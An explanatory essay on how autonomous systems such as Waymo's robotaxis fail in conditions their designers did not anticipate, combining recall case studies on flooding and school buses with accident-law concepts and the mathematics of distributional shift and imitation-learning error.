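# Autonomous systems in environments their designers did not anticipate: distributional shift and accident liability

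## What the machines do and what accident law asks

An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts without a human instruction for each act. Driverless taxis are the most familiar kind. Others include trading programs, some weapons, and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The builders cannot list every situation the system will meet, so it will eventually act in circumstances that nobody considered during design. Engineers study why behaviour that was reliable in testing fails in those circumstances, and lawyers study who is at fault, or who pays, when the failure hurts someone. The two professions do not always mean the same thing by "unanticipated" conditions.

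On 20 April 2026, an empty driverless taxi belonging to Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that the flood washed the car into Salado Creek in San Antonio, Texas, and that nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its vehicles capable of running without a driver.

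Waymo already knew that flooding could affect its cars. It had previously halted operations because of floods in Phoenix, according to Government Technology, and another of its cars had become stranded in floodwater earlier that April. It is less clear whether Waymo had ever tested its cars against deep water on a faster road. The company left the space for the cause of the defect blank on the recall form. If a passenger had drowned, a court would have had to decide who was liable for the death, and whether it mattered that the makers knew about floods in general but had perhaps not considered one like this.

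### The loop of sensing, deciding and acting

In *Machines Without Principals*, the Georgetown law professor David Vladeck (2014) describes full autonomy with the phrase "sense-think-act", which he takes from theorists of artificial intelligence. The three steps form a loop because each act changes what the machine senses next. When a car brakes, for example, the traffic behind it gets closer, and the car must sense and respond to that too.

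A Waymo car uses three kinds of sensor. Lidar measures the shape of the surroundings with laser light, cameras capture colour and writing, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain or fog. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the car processes the sensor readings. One component merges them quickly enough for split-second reactions. A slower one, a model trained on both images and language, interprets unusual scenes. A third component uses the results to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car. A separate validation layer checks the path before the car follows it.

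Waymo illustrates the slower component with the example of a vehicle on fire. The lane beside the vehicle may be physically clear, so a system that looked only for obstacles would drive past. The slower model can signal the car to turn around or take another route. A flooded lane presents much the same difficulty because nothing solid blocks it.

Splitting the loop into steps helps to locate a failure. In San Antonio the sensors registered the water, so the fault seems to lie in the decision to continue, although judging whether water is too deep to cross is partly perception and partly choice. When Waymo filed a recall over freeway construction zones in July, it cited both kinds of fault as possible causes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company stated that its cars might enter these zones at speed because they failed to recognise them, wrongly gave priority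 to avoiding other hazards, or both. An engineer would look for the first fault in the perception system and for the second in how the car ranks dangers. A lawyer trying to show that someone was careless would need different evidence for each.

### Written rules and learned policies

The middle step of the loop depends on a policy, the rule that determines what a machine does in response to what it senses. Programmers can write the policy themselves or have a computer derive it from data.

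The heading mode of an aircraft autopilot is a clear case of a written policy. The pilot selects a heading. The autopilot compares it with the current one, works out the direction and size of the turn, picks a bank angle (usually 30 degrees or less) and moves the control surfaces. A simplified version fits on one line:

bank angle = k × (selected heading − current heading), with a maximum of 30 degrees

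Here k is a number the engineers choose. Anyone who reads the line can tell what the aircraft will do for any pair of headings, even when the result is foolish. The US Federal Aviation Administration's pilot training chapter *Automated Flight Control* warns that in this mode the autopilot ignores the programmed route and will hold the heading "until fuel starvation".

A learned policy has no such line to read. In the simplest form of training, engineers collect a large number N of recorded situations s, each paired with the action a that a good driver took. The policy is a mathematical function π with a great many adjustable numbers, written together as θ, and a computer searches for the values of θ that make this average as small as possible:

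(1/N) × Σ L(π_θ(s), a)

L is a penalty that grows as the policy's action departs from the good driver's action, and Σ adds up the penalties over all N records. Nobody specifies what the policy should do at a flooded road, so its behaviour there depends on whichever numbers worked best across all the records. If one record in a million shows deep water, handling water badly adds almost nothing to the average penalty, unless the engineers give that record more weight. If no record shows it, the average contains no information about water. Training this way leaves the policy vulnerable to distributional shift, the difference between the situations a system learned from and those it meets in use.

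The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law reform body for England and Wales, contrasts machine-learning systems with older rule-based ones. People supplied the rules for the older systems, which gave the same output for the same input and were more predictable. Machine-learning systems derive their behaviour from data, and even their developers find it hard to know why they produce a given output. The Commission treats this adaptiveness, together with the ability to work with little or no human oversight, as a main source of legal difficulty.

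Real vehicles combine the two kinds of policy. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the validation layer checks every path the learned system proposes against fixed limits drawn from physics and traffic law, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer also uses machine learning. It catches only the dangers its limits cover. Driving slowly into standing water need not break a traffic law or lead to a collision, and the recall form does not record what the validation layer did on 20 April.

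### Training, testing and deployment

Besides training on recorded driving, Waymo uses reinforcement learning, in which the policy drives in a simulator, receives rewards or penalties for what it does, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. The company trains large models first, then transfers what they have learned to smaller ones that can run on a car's own computer.

Testing also relies on simulation, since engineers can hardly stage a car cutting across three freeway lanes on a public road. The crudest method replays a recording, in which the surrounding traffic cannot react to the tested car, whereas in a closed-loop simulation the other vehicles respond. Waymo (2026) put its virtual driving at billions of miles when describing a simulator that generates artificial camera and lidar images. The value of those miles depends on how closely the simulated world resembles the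 real one, and outsiders have little evidence for judging that. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi, a competitor, gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7 per cent by its own method, that other companies do not share similar measurements, and that Waymo cites internal benchmarks. Simulation also covers only the scenes that a person or program has generated. Waymo presents it as a way to discover and test some of the rarest events before its cars meet them, because driving on real roads cannot expose every edge case, meaning a rare situation at the margin of what a system can handle.

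The company deploys the system once its safety reviewers accept the results and approve it for an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and times in which it is supposed to work. In the improvement cycle Waymo describes, software then flags poor driving by the fleet, engineers use those events as new training data, and the revised policy goes through simulation and review before it reaches the road.

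Waymo's response to the flood shows that a policy's domain can be changed without changing the policy. On the day of the accident Waymo narrowed the domain, using weather controls and altered maps to keep its cars away from faster roads likely to flood. This interim remedy made the cars less likely to meet deep water but did not change how they would respond to it. The following month another Waymo was stranded after a downpour in Atlanta, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). By the time the San Antonio service reopened to passengers in September, the company had also changed the software that detects floodwater and adjusts the route.

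### How a driverless car differs from an autopilot

Vladeck argues against treating driverless cars like the autopilots in airliners, though the law has coped with autopilots for decades. An autopilot performs a fairly simple set of tasks. It holds a course that the pilots chose, correcting for wind, and generally takes no account of other traffic. A driverless car has to pick its own lane and route through traffic, weather and detours that change by the second.

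The other reason is the pilot. Under US regulations, the pilot in command "is directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft (eCFR, *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). The FAA (2022) expects at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times, notice when it is not working safely and correct it promptly. So when an autopilot meets something its designers never considered, a trained person is there whose job includes dealing with it. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) says that pilots bring resilience by managing failures and environments that the designer did not anticipate.

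The same framework calls automation "autonomous" only if it performs a task without supervision and the pilot has no means of performing the task instead. Because nobody can step in, such automation must find and carry out appropriate behaviour in "all possible operational conditions". An empty taxi at the edge of a flood is in the same position. Testing a sample of conditions cannot show that a learned policy meets this standard.

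Human supervision also has drawbacks. Vladeck points out that a driver who takes the wheel may have missed a car in the blind spot and will react more slowly than the machine, so designers may have good reason to discourage drivers from intervening.

### The terms of accident law

A tort is an act or omission that causes a legally recognised harm for which the injured person can sue. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), US tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case.

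The commonest tort is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Suppose a passenger in the San Antonio car had been injured and sued Waymo. She would have to prove four things:

- Duty: Waymo owed her reasonable care. This is rarely in doubt, since a company owes that duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as Lawfare puts it.
- Breach: Waymo fell short of reasonable care, perhaps by keeping its cars on the road in heavy rain after one had already been stranded.
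- Injury: she suffered harm of a kind the law recognises.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them was direct enough. On this second point courts usually limit liability to injuries that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated, a test called foreseeability.

All four concern the conduct of people and companies. The car owes no duty because it is not a legal person. In an ordinary taxi crash, the passenger can point to a careless driver, and the driver's employer generally pays for negligence on the job. If there is no driver, she has to look for carelessness among those who designed the system, tested it or decided to send the car out in the rain.

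Strict liability does not require a finding of carelessness. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. The neighbour must pay in both cases, however careful he was, because the law classes these activities as abnormally dangerous.

Product liability covers harm from defective products. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* calls it a mixture of tort and contract law. A claimant may rely on negligence or on strict liability. Under strict liability, she need not show that the seller was careless, but she must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused her injury. One argument for this rule is that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than the person hurt. The rule fits robotaxis imperfectly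 because Waymo owns all the recalled vehicles and sells rides in them, so a passenger would first have to persuade the court that a product had been sold.

These claims mainly seek compensation, so a defendant who negligently does $3,000 of damage may have to pay the owner $3,000. Regulation, by contrast, allows an agency to act before anyone is injured. No one had a personal injury to sue over in San Antonio, but federal rules still governed the recall, and NHTSA required Waymo by letter to describe its permanent remedy in an amended report. Punishment focuses on the wrongdoer and may take the form of a criminal prosecution or, in a civil suit over especially bad conduct, punitive damages on top of compensation. Government agencies can also seek civil penalties. Vladeck cites a 1984 civil-penalty case against the maker of a defective robotic pitching machine, in which the court remarked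 that "robots cannot be sued".

### Vladeck's question

In 2014 Vladeck argued that existing liability rules had worked well enough for earlier machines because even the sophisticated ones were tools whose decisions people could trace to human design and programming. Fully autonomous machines, he said, would act on information they gathered and analysed themselves, often in circumstances their creators had not anticipated. He asked what liability rules should apply to them, especially when nobody could trace an injury to human error.

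When he wrote, Google's driverless cars still carried a person in the driver's seat. The car in the 2026 flood had nobody in it, and the case does not fit clearly on either side of the distinction he drew. The company knew that roads flood, and the car detected the water, but it is unclear whether someone made a bad choice about how the car should respond to that water on that road or no one made that choice at all.

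## Behaviour that the programming does not settle in advance

Vladeck expected driverless cars to have some accidents however well people designed them, and to act at times "in ways that are not necessarily ordained by their programming". Someone who says this about a machine could mean any of four things:

- The behaviour was unwritten: no person specified it.
- The behaviour was unpredicted: no person expected it.
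- The behaviour was unpredictable: no person could have expected it, even with every test and analysis available at the time.
- The behaviour was uncontrollable: no person could have prevented or stopped it.

One of these claims can easily be true when another is false. A learned policy may stop at red lights, as everyone predicts, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to. A typing error can make a program do something that a person did write but nobody predicted. A casino cannot predict its roulette wheel, but it controls its losses by limiting the stakes. A driver whose car has begun to slide on ice may know exactly where it will end up and be unable to change that. If nobody could have predicted something, then nobody did predict it, except by a lucky guess. But an accident that a company did not expect may still have been predictable, because the company may not have looked for the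 risk.

The claims also need different evidence. Code and design documents show what people wrote, and emails and test plans may show what they expected. To decide whether anyone could have predicted the behaviour, an investigator has to consider tests that the company never ran, and to decide whether anyone could have controlled it, precautions that the company never took.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody is responsible for damage caused by a learning robot whose behaviour nobody could predict. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) sets out his reasoning. Programmers, manufacturers and users may be unable to predict what a learning robot will do in normal use, so none of them fully controls the events that lead to damage, and people are responsible only for what they control. Marino and Tamburrini reply that this could at most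 rule out moral blame, because the law already holds parents, pet owners and factory owners liable for some damage they did not control. The step from unpredictability to a lack of control is also doubtful, since a dog's owner may be unable to predict when it will lunge but can still limit the harm by keeping it on a lead.

### Fixed programs that surprise their authors

A program can surprise the person who wrote it even if it involves neither chance nor machine learning. For example, a program might take a whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat this until the result is 1. Starting from 26, this takes 10 steps, but starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and the number peaks at 9,232.

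The program is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. Its author knows both rules completely but still has to work out what they lead to, which is easy enough here because anyone can run the program and look.

A car is harder to check in this way because the input is everything its sensors register during a drive, and nobody has that until the drive is over. Engineers can run the software beforehand only on inputs they have recorded or invented. If the software is deterministic and the car kept full records, they can reproduce unexpected behaviour afterwards, but they may not have found it in advance.

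### Where the surprises come from

A learned policy's numbers usually stay fixed once training ends, so it can be as deterministic as the program above. Since engineers cannot read off what it will do, they rely on statistics instead. Marino and Tamburrini examine a demanding kind of statistical guarantee called probably approximately correct learning, which has this form:

P(error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The error is the share of situations that the learned policy gets wrong, ε is the largest error the engineers will accept, and δ is the largest chance they will accept that training produces a policy with a larger error. The guarantee does not identify the situations that go wrong or limit the harm they cause. If ε is one in a thousand, a policy that waits too long at one school bus in a thousand satisfies the guarantee, and so does a policy that drives past one school bus in a thousand while children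 are crossing. The guarantee also depends on the training examples coming from a fixed distribution and carrying correct labels, which engineers often cannot confirm.

Engineers usually test the policy on examples that they kept out of training. Good results suggest that it will handle new situations well, provided the examples are representative of those situations. Marino and Tamburrini regard that assumption as no easier to justify than any other inference from past cases to future ones, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of induction.

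Written rules can interact in ways their programmers did not expect. A program with 40 rules has 780 pairs of rules, and testing each rule separately will not reveal a conflict between two of them. A conflict can also stay hidden for years. A car might have one rule that keeps it still while a school bus has its stop arm out, and another that makes it move on when it is probably blocking a bus or an ambulance. The programmers had ambulances in mind and let the second rule override the first. The second rule applies when the estimated probability that the other vehicle is trying to get past exceeds 0.5. For a stopped school bus the estimate is normally about 0.2, so the car waits. Then the engineers, without changing either rule, install a new method of estimating the probability. It is more accurate overall but occasionally gives 0.6 for a stopped school bus, and the car drives off.

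A machine's behaviour also depends on information it receives in the field. Its programming may settle how it responds to an answer without settling what the answer will be. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an example from Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and asked the company's remote assistance staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, but a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus. There was no crash. The programmers may well have intended the car to stop, ask and follow the answer, but the wrong answer came from the worker.

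Finally, some machines keep learning after they are sold. Marino and Tamburrini consider household robots that learn general rules of behaviour from experience. A buyer would like the manual to guarantee how the robot will act in normal conditions, but the maker may be unable to promise that. Two robots that left the factory identical could behave differently after a year of learning in different homes, and neither would still be running the policy that the maker tested.

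Waymo's improvement cycle is more centralised, with a review before each new version reaches the fleet. A car may still behave differently from one month to the next, but each change has a date and somebody approved it. Waymo could therefore trace its 2025 trouble with school buses to a particular release.

### The school-bus recall

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to remain stopped. In September 2025 some Waymo cars began to slow or stop for school buses and then drive on too soon. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

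Waymo's software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August Waymo produced a release that changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a car that was waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

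This closely resembles the imaginary car with two rules, in which a new estimate exposed an existing conflict. Waymo did not say how much of either component engineers wrote and how much the software learned from data, so a learned policy may also have contributed.

The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Nobody issued a traffic citation, and Waymo found the case through its own monitoring. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports of a Waymo driving around a school bus in Atlanta, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The Atlanta car had come out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it.

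In October, Waymo's engineers identified the interaction while investigating a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped school buses. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction before the next scheduled release. All affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The corrected software no longer prioritises keeping out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus.

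Waymo's Safety Board decided on a formal recall on 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and the company filed the report on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo told NHTSA that it knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and that no collisions had occurred.

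In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* of 3 December 2025, NHTSA referred to "unexpected driving behaviors" and asked Waymo to explain the decision-making behind each possible violation. If a car's behaviour could not be understood from video alone, Waymo was to add views of what the perception and planning software had been doing. The regulator evidently thought that unexpected behaviour could still be explained.

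### Incidents after the fix

Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses. On 20 November the Austin school district wrote that five incidents had happened that month after software updates, according to Carrier Management (2026). Some of those cars may not yet have received the correction, which took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet, but that does not explain the later cases. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, the latest of them two days old. In the spring the NTSB added an incident of 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

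On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether Waymo's fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query is not a finding that the fix failed, but most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

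It is hard to judge how serious it is that most of the incidents came after the fix. The agency kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction was complete, and nearly a year then passed before the query, so most incidents could have come after the correction even if it had halved their rate. The figures do show that the problem continued after a fix that Waymo had described as sufficient.

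Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the company also promised to answer the regulator's questions and favoured further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time. The lack of citations is some evidence of improvement, especially where buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, as the Austin bus did in January. But the months since March include the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without being cited, as happened in the first known case.

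### Which of the four claims fit

Human decisions partly determined this behaviour. People decided that the cars should keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, and they chose the new prediction method. As far as the recall report shows, nobody programmed the cars to drive past stopped school buses, which resulted from the combined effect of those decisions.

Waymo probably did not predict the behaviour in September. It sent the release to most of its fleet, learned of the problem from events on the road, and then hurried out a correction. By late November, the school district had told Waymo that its cars were still passing buses, so further incidents of that kind were no longer unexpected, even if their exact cause was.

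The case for calling it unpredictable is much weaker. A stopped school bus is an ordinary sight on American roads, and Waymo had designed its software to deal with one. The mistake may have been rare, though. In January 2026 Waymo said its vehicles encountered school buses thousands of times a week, according to Carrier Management, and it knew of only 12 related citations over about seven weeks of the previous autumn. Suppose, for illustration, that the August release went wrong in one encounter in a thousand. The chance that n independent simulated encounters would all go well is then 0.999ⁿ, which is about 61 per cent for 500 encounters and 5 per cent for 3,000. A small test could easily have missed the fault, while a larger one would probably have caught it if the simulated buses were realistic enough to trigger it. Three thousand encounters is not many for a company that simulates billions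 of miles. Engineers who suspected that the new predictions might affect the priority-vehicle feature could also have searched for the conflict directly.

Waymo did not disclose what tests it ran before the release, so it remains possible that reasonable testing would have missed the fault. Even then, a maker that picks a method whose results it cannot predict has arguably chosen to accept that unpredictability.

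Waymo could have controlled the behaviour. It could have held back the release, and the first cars received a correction six days after Waymo decided on it. The Austin school district proposed a cruder measure, keeping the cars off the road in the mornings and afternoons of school days, which would have worked without anyone understanding the fault. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused to suspend service in school districts because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

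Waymo also maintained that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. That may be true, and five other vehicles passed the same Austin bus on 12 January. If Waymo was right, withdrawing its cars could have exposed children to worse drivers. That might be a reason for Waymo not to have used its control over the cars, but it had that control either way.

Waymo could decide when and where its cars drove, but the later incidents suggest it had more trouble making them behave correctly once they reached a school bus.

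### Testing Vladeck's phrase

Taken literally, Vladeck's phrase does not describe the defect behind Waymo's recall. The software classified the car as blocking a priority vehicle and, as programmed for that situation, moved the car on. The programming ordained the result, given what the sensors had registered. The same would be true of any deterministic program, including one with a learned policy.

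If the phrase means that the programmers did not intend what the car did, it covers the school-bus case but also every ordinary software bug, so it cannot identify a new class of machine that needs new liability rules.

A footnote in Vladeck's essay gives a narrower version, describing a machine that has to "learn" how to decide when it meets a situation "not within the contemplation of the machine's programmers". Waymo's programmers had contemplated stopped school buses, but they seem to have missed an effect of their own change to the software. By contrast, the events Vladeck lists just before the quoted phrase are mostly surprises from outside, such as a falling tree limb or a child running into the road.

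Vladeck would probably have considered the recalled defect one of the easier cases. He thought settled product liability law could deal with human error in design, even in a fully autonomous machine. Within about six weeks of the first known event, Waymo's engineers traced this defect to a change with a known date.

The incidents after November 2025 may have other causes. In the January case the car stopped, and a person then gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Soon after the investigation opened, Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

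## Distributional shift

Waymo's school-bus fault appeared because the company changed its software while the buses stayed the same. Distributional shift, a change in the conditions around a policy, can make the policy fail even when nobody has modified it. Engineers describe this shift with probabilities.

Let x be what a machine senses and y the correct output, such as stopping or driving on. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pair. The training data follow one joint distribution, called the training distribution, and the situations the machine encounters in use may follow another. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) defines dataset shift, another name for distributional shift, as a difference between the two. A car can therefore face a shift in the scenes it encounters, in the correct response to those scenes, or in both.

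### Covariate, label and concept shift

There are two ways to split a joint distribution into factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the probability that y is correct given the input x. Researchers classify shifts by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct response to each input does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. A car trained in Phoenix sunshine faces covariate shift in a snowstorm, where a pedestrian on a crossing looks different but the car should still stop for her.

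In label shift, the correct outputs become more or less common, while the scenes that go with each output look the same as before. Suppose a car learned during the summer holidays, when 1 per cent of the school buses it met were loading children. In term time the figure is 10 per cent, although a loading bus looks the same. From far away, the car's camera picks up a flicker that a loading bus is 20 times as likely to produce as any other bus. The probability that the bus is loading is then about 17 per cent in the holidays and 69 per cent in term. A policy learned in the holidays might therefore drive on in term time when it should brake.

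Concept shift changes the correct response to the same input. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a policy on driving in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and ran it in a simulation of Boston, where traffic keeps right. In one scene, one of the four cars the policy controlled drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds, and none of the four reached its destination. More training in Singapore would not have taught the policy to keep right. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and correct answers.

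Real changes of setting tend to mix these types. Boston and Singapore, for example, also differ in road layout. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) points out that meaningful predictions under shift require an assumption about how the two distributions differ. Anyone who expects a car to cope in a new city is relying on such an assumption, whether or not they state it.

### A change in the mix

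A shift need not involve anything the system has never seen. Imagine a policy that makes errors in 1 per cent of common scenes and 40 per cent of rare ones, such as roads under water. In training and testing, rare scenes make up 0.1 per cent of the total, so the overall error is

0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 40% ≈ 1.04%

Then a wet season raises the share of rare scenes to 5 per cent:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%

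The error rate has nearly tripled, although the policy has not changed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies this as sub-population shift, in which the same groups of cases appear in new proportions. A monitor that checks for individual unfamiliar inputs might not detect the shift, because the training data included every kind of scene.

An average like this can also lead engineers to work on the wrong problem, because rare scenes cause about 4 per cent of the errors in testing but 68 per cent in the wet season. Halving the error on common scenes improves the test result from 1.04 to 0.54 per cent, but reduces the wet-season error only to about 2.5 per cent. Halving the error on rare scenes instead improves the test result only to 1.02 per cent, but reduces the wet-season error to 1.95 per cent.

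### A limit on error in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much worse a rule can do when it moves from the setting where it was learned, the source, to a new one, the target. For a rule h that gives yes-or-no answers, such as whether a lane is safe to enter, they proved that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h), the source error, is the share of answers that h gets wrong in the source, and ε_T(h) is the share it gets wrong in the target.

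The divergence, d(S, T), measures how different the source and target settings are for this kind of rule. Two rules that the learning method could have produced may disagree with each other more often in one setting than in the other. The divergence is twice the largest such difference across all pairs of rules. Estimating it requires samples of inputs from both settings, but not the correct answers for those inputs.

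The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors in the two settings that any single rule can achieve. The rule that achieves it is called the best joint hypothesis.

The proof compares h with the best joint hypothesis, h*. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the target exceeds their rate in the source by at most half the divergence. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most the sum of its source error, half the divergence, and λ, which is the sum of the errors of h* in the source and the target.

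If the source error is 1 per cent, half the divergence is 6 per cent and λ is 2 per cent, the target error cannot exceed 9 per cent and may be much lower. Under concept shift, however, λ can make the limit useless. Suppose roads in Boston and Singapore looked identical and the question was whether to keep left. Every answer that is right in one city would be wrong in the other, so any rule's two error rates would add up to 100 per cent, and λ would be 100 per cent too. The limit should be uninformative in this case, because data from Singapore could not settle what to do in Boston.

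The theorem explains when learning can carry over to a new setting, but it can rarely be used to certify a real system. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating λ usually requires some correct answers from the target, and a company with many of these could measure the target error directly. Estimating the divergence requires samples of target inputs. Waymo could collect these by driving around a new city before opening a service there, but no company can set out to collect samples of conditions it has not anticipated. Computing the divergence exactly is also intractable for most useful classes of rules, so researchers approximate it.

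The samples add uncertainty of their own. When Ben-David's team estimated the divergence from m samples of each setting, they had to add another term to the limit:

4 × √((2D log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

D, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the class of rules can label in every possible way, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. With a million samples from each setting, a VC dimension of 1,000 and δ at 5 per cent, this term alone is about 0.68, so the theorem would allow an error rate of 68 per cent even if no mistakes had been observed.

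Engineers sometimes try to reduce the divergence by processing the inputs until the two settings look alike. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) warns that this may not tighten the limit, because it can also raise λ. A filter that made a flooded road look like a dry one would reduce the divergence but also remove the information the car needs.

### Errors that lead to more errors

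The theorem assumes that each setting is fixed, but a machine's actions change what it senses next. For example, a policy may learn to steer by imitating careful drivers, who stay near the middle of the lane. A small steering error takes the car towards the edge. The training data contain few scenes from that position, so the next steering decision is less reliable and may take the car further out. The car can therefore leave its training distribution even on the road where the policy was trained.

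Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Consider a policy that has learned to imitate an expert on a task of 1,000 steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. If the policy has a 0.0001 probability of departing from the expert's action in situations the expert encounters, its total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as 100, because errors can compound. If each error affected only one step, the extra cost would be at most 0.1. At ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps is less than two minutes of driving.

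*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal explanation. The probability that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the policy never recovers, it does badly in all T − t + 1 remaining steps, counting the one with the error. Summing over every t gives an expected total of about 48 bad steps in the same example, because roughly one drive in ten contains an error and such a drive has about 500 bad steps on average.

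Ross and colleagues say that the cost does grow quadratically in some problems. Errors in ordinary driving are often easier to recover from, since a car near the edge of its lane can usually steer back. In their remedy, DAgger, the learned policy acts during training and the expert says what to do in the situations it reaches. Engineers add those answers to the data, retrain the policy and repeat. The extra cost is then roughly uTε, where ε now refers to situations the learned policy reaches and u is the most that one error can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u is 5, the cost in the example falls to 0.5. But if an error cannot be undone, such as driving into deep water, u may be nearly as large as T and the advantage disappears.

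Later work is less pessimistic about plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the expert's action. They assumed that the method can represent the expert's policy and that one policy applies at every step. If the expert also always acts the same way in the same situation, the learned policy's shortfall relative to the expert, for a given number of demonstrations, can grow in proportion to T instead of T². Human drivers are less consistent than this, and for experts who vary, Foster and colleagues found that quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable. Continuous actions such as steering angles can be harder still, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs a case in which deviations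 grow exponentially over time.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that engineers who train several policies to avoid these problems may not be able to tell from test scores which one to keep. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those models may behave very differently on data from outside that distribution.

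In one experiment, researchers trained 50 image classifiers on the same data with the same method. The classifiers differed only in their random seed, an arbitrary number that determines things like the starting values of a model's parameters. On the ordinary test, their average accuracy was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the ordinary images did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones.

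A similar effect appeared in a medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease. Two models that differed only in their random seed gave nearly identical confidence estimates for images from the four types of camera used in training, but diverged on images from a fifth type.

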